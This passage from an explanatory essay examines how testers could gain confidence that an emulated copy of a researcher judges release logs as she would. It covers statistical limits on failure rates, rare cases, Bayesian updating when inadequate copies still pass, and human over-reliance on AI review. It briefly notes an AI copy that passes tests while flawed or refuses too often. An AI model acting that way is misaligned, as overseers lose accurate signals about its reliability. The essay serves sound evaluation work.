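When p is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1 percent. (A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

The limit holds only for cases like those tested. If the logs came at random from ordinary work, and one in 200 resembled Thursday's, the copy saw only about 15 like it. With all 15 decided correctly, the failure rate on logs of this kind could still be as high as 18 percent, at the same level of confidence. The testers would need 3,000 such logs to bring that limit down to 0.1 percent.

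The researcher's record contains three or four hard cases. The testers would have to invent the rest, which would reflect their own idea of what makes a case hard. Mineault and colleagues note that self-driving cars have had this problem, because their data contained too few of the rare situations where mistakes are most serious.

The same caution applies to results averaged over many people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* looks separately at people who score unusually high or low on a personality trait. A model that gives near-average answers for everyone will be most wrong about these people, and someone who refuses to sign when everyone around her wants her to may well be one of them.

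The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 30 logs and reworded each one 100 times, they would have 3,000 trials. But if the copy treats every version of a log alike, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the limit rises to about 10 percent.

The testers also need to know which decisions are wrong. If the standard is what the researcher would do, she has to judge the logs herself before the scan, and at ten a day that would take 300 working days. If she would reject a particular log only seven times in ten, the copy hasn't failed by accepting it once.

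Even a low failure rate can be too high if the copy makes enough decisions. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a copy that reviews 200 releases a year makes one mistake every five years on average. But software is easy to duplicate, and if many instances together reviewed 100,000 releases a year, they would make about 100 mistakes a year.

Jones, Tong and colleagues studied this problem in language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful response, and found that the highest probability they observed grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

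Engineers might be able to do something similar with an emulation by restarting it from a saved state and giving it the same log many times, which nobody could do with the researcher herself. If the emulation is conscious, putting it through thousands of stressful days would be a serious moral problem. The forecast would also apply only to more logs from the same source, so it might miss a new kind of case.

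### How much a passed test should raise confidence

Even if someone could deduce an emulation's behavior from its state and rules, the evidence that the emulation is detailed enough would still be inductive. Passing a test can strengthen that evidence, but less so the more often inadequate copies also pass.

As an invented example, suppose the colleagues think there is a 60 percent chance that a model of neurons and synapses has enough detail to preserve the researcher's values and judgment. If it does, the emulation has a 95 percent chance of passing the battery, since errors in the scan could still make it fail. Let q be the chance that an emulation with too little detail passes anyway. After a pass, the probability that the level is sufficient is

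(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4q)

If insufficient copies pass half the time, the probability rises from 0.60 to only 0.74. If they pass 5 percent of the time, it rises to 0.97. If they pass as often as sufficient ones do, it stays at 0.60. An imitator tested on questions like those in its training data is close to this last case.

Repeating an easy test doesn't necessarily help. If a copy with missing chemistry passed because nothing in the test depended on that chemistry, it will pass again. A second test helps if it could expose a different weakness, such as by simulating a week without sleep. If half of the insufficient copies that passed the first test would fail the second, and sufficient copies again pass 95 percent of the time, the probability that a copy is sufficient rises to 0.84 after it passes both.

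To estimate q, testers need copies they know are inadequate. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and testing how far simpler models can depart from it before the effects are noticeable. Linssen and Koene similarly suggest comparing an emulation with versions with different settings, such as larger time steps. If engineers removed various processes from a detailed emulation of a mouse and the battery missed half of the losses, its q for those losses would be about 0.5.

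Nobody has a gold standard for a human brain, so for a long time any value of q for a human battery will be partly a guess based on animals. Expert intuition may not help much either. When Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how digital twins would perform in their studies, the experts were generally wrong.

Even if the probability that the level of description is sufficient is 0.97, the probability that this copy will refuse when the researcher would could be lower, because the scan might have missed some of her synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that such omissions could erase or distort memories, and they could presumably also affect how the copy weighs a risk.

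### What each position would have to show

Supporters of the four main positions would need different evidence, because each kind of copy could fail in its own way.

| Position | What must be copied | What evidence would justify trust | What failure could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional organization is enough | The organization of her parts, in enough detail to fix her dispositions | Differences left out of the description don't change her likely decisions, including under stress and after learning | Two states that the description treats as one lead to different decisions in a condition nobody tested |
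| Imitating outputs is enough | What she says and does | The copy predicts her costly choices in unfamiliar cases much better than a model of a typical reviewer does | It has learned a rule that fits her record but not her next hard case |
| Neurons and synapses must be copied | Her neurons, their connections and strengths, and the rules by which these change | Emulations of individual animals predict what those animals do in new conditions and after learning, and checks of her own scan find few errors | A missing process or a wrong learning rule changes its decisions months later |
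| Chemistry, metabolism and the body must be included | Also her neuromodulators and hormones, and perhaps her metabolism and bodily signals | The copy responds as she did to illness, medicines, hunger and lack of sleep | An unmeasured interaction matters only in a rare bodily state, or the copy behaves correctly but feels nothing |

Adding biological detail doesn't reduce the need for behavioral tests, because it also adds settings that could be wrong. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a biophysically detailed model might still have an advantage, because it might fail in more human ways. A reviewer's colleagues know what mistakes people make when tired and can watch for them, whereas a model that only imitates the reviewer's behavior might make mistakes that no person would.

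### Advice and unsupervised decisions

The amount of this evidence the colleagues need depends on what they want the copy to do. Suppose another reviewer asks it which parts of a routine log deserve attention, and then reads the whole log herself. If the copy misses 5 of every 100 faults and she catches 9 in 10 of those, one fault in 200 gets past both. The procedure model might be good enough for this job, or even an imitator if it had done well on a few hundred routine logs.

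A more elaborate imitator might add little accuracy. *Twin-2K-500* reports that more than a dozen ways of building digital twins, with different models, prompts and formats, gave broadly similar accuracy.

Checking protects people less if the reviewer starts to depend on the copy. If she skims the logs because the copy is usually right, and catches only half the faults the copy misses, one fault in 40 gets through. She is also least able to check its advice on unfamiliar cases, where she may not know the right answer and would most want the researcher's judgment.

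If the copy approves releases and nobody reads the logs, a mistake could injure someone before anyone notices. The colleagues would then need evidence from rare and stressful cases, evidence that the copy stays reliable as it learns, and tests that an inadequate copy would be unlikely to pass. They would also need to know that it acts on its judgment, which a copy with a crude steering subsystem might not do.

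A company could also let the copy block a release but not approve one. A mistaken refusal would cause a delay and a second review, and a person would still have to approve any release the copy wrongly failed to block. The colleagues could accept a much coarser copy in this role, provided it didn't refuse so often that people began to ignore it. But the arrangement would lose most of its value if managers began to treat the lack of a refusal as approval and stopped reading the logs.
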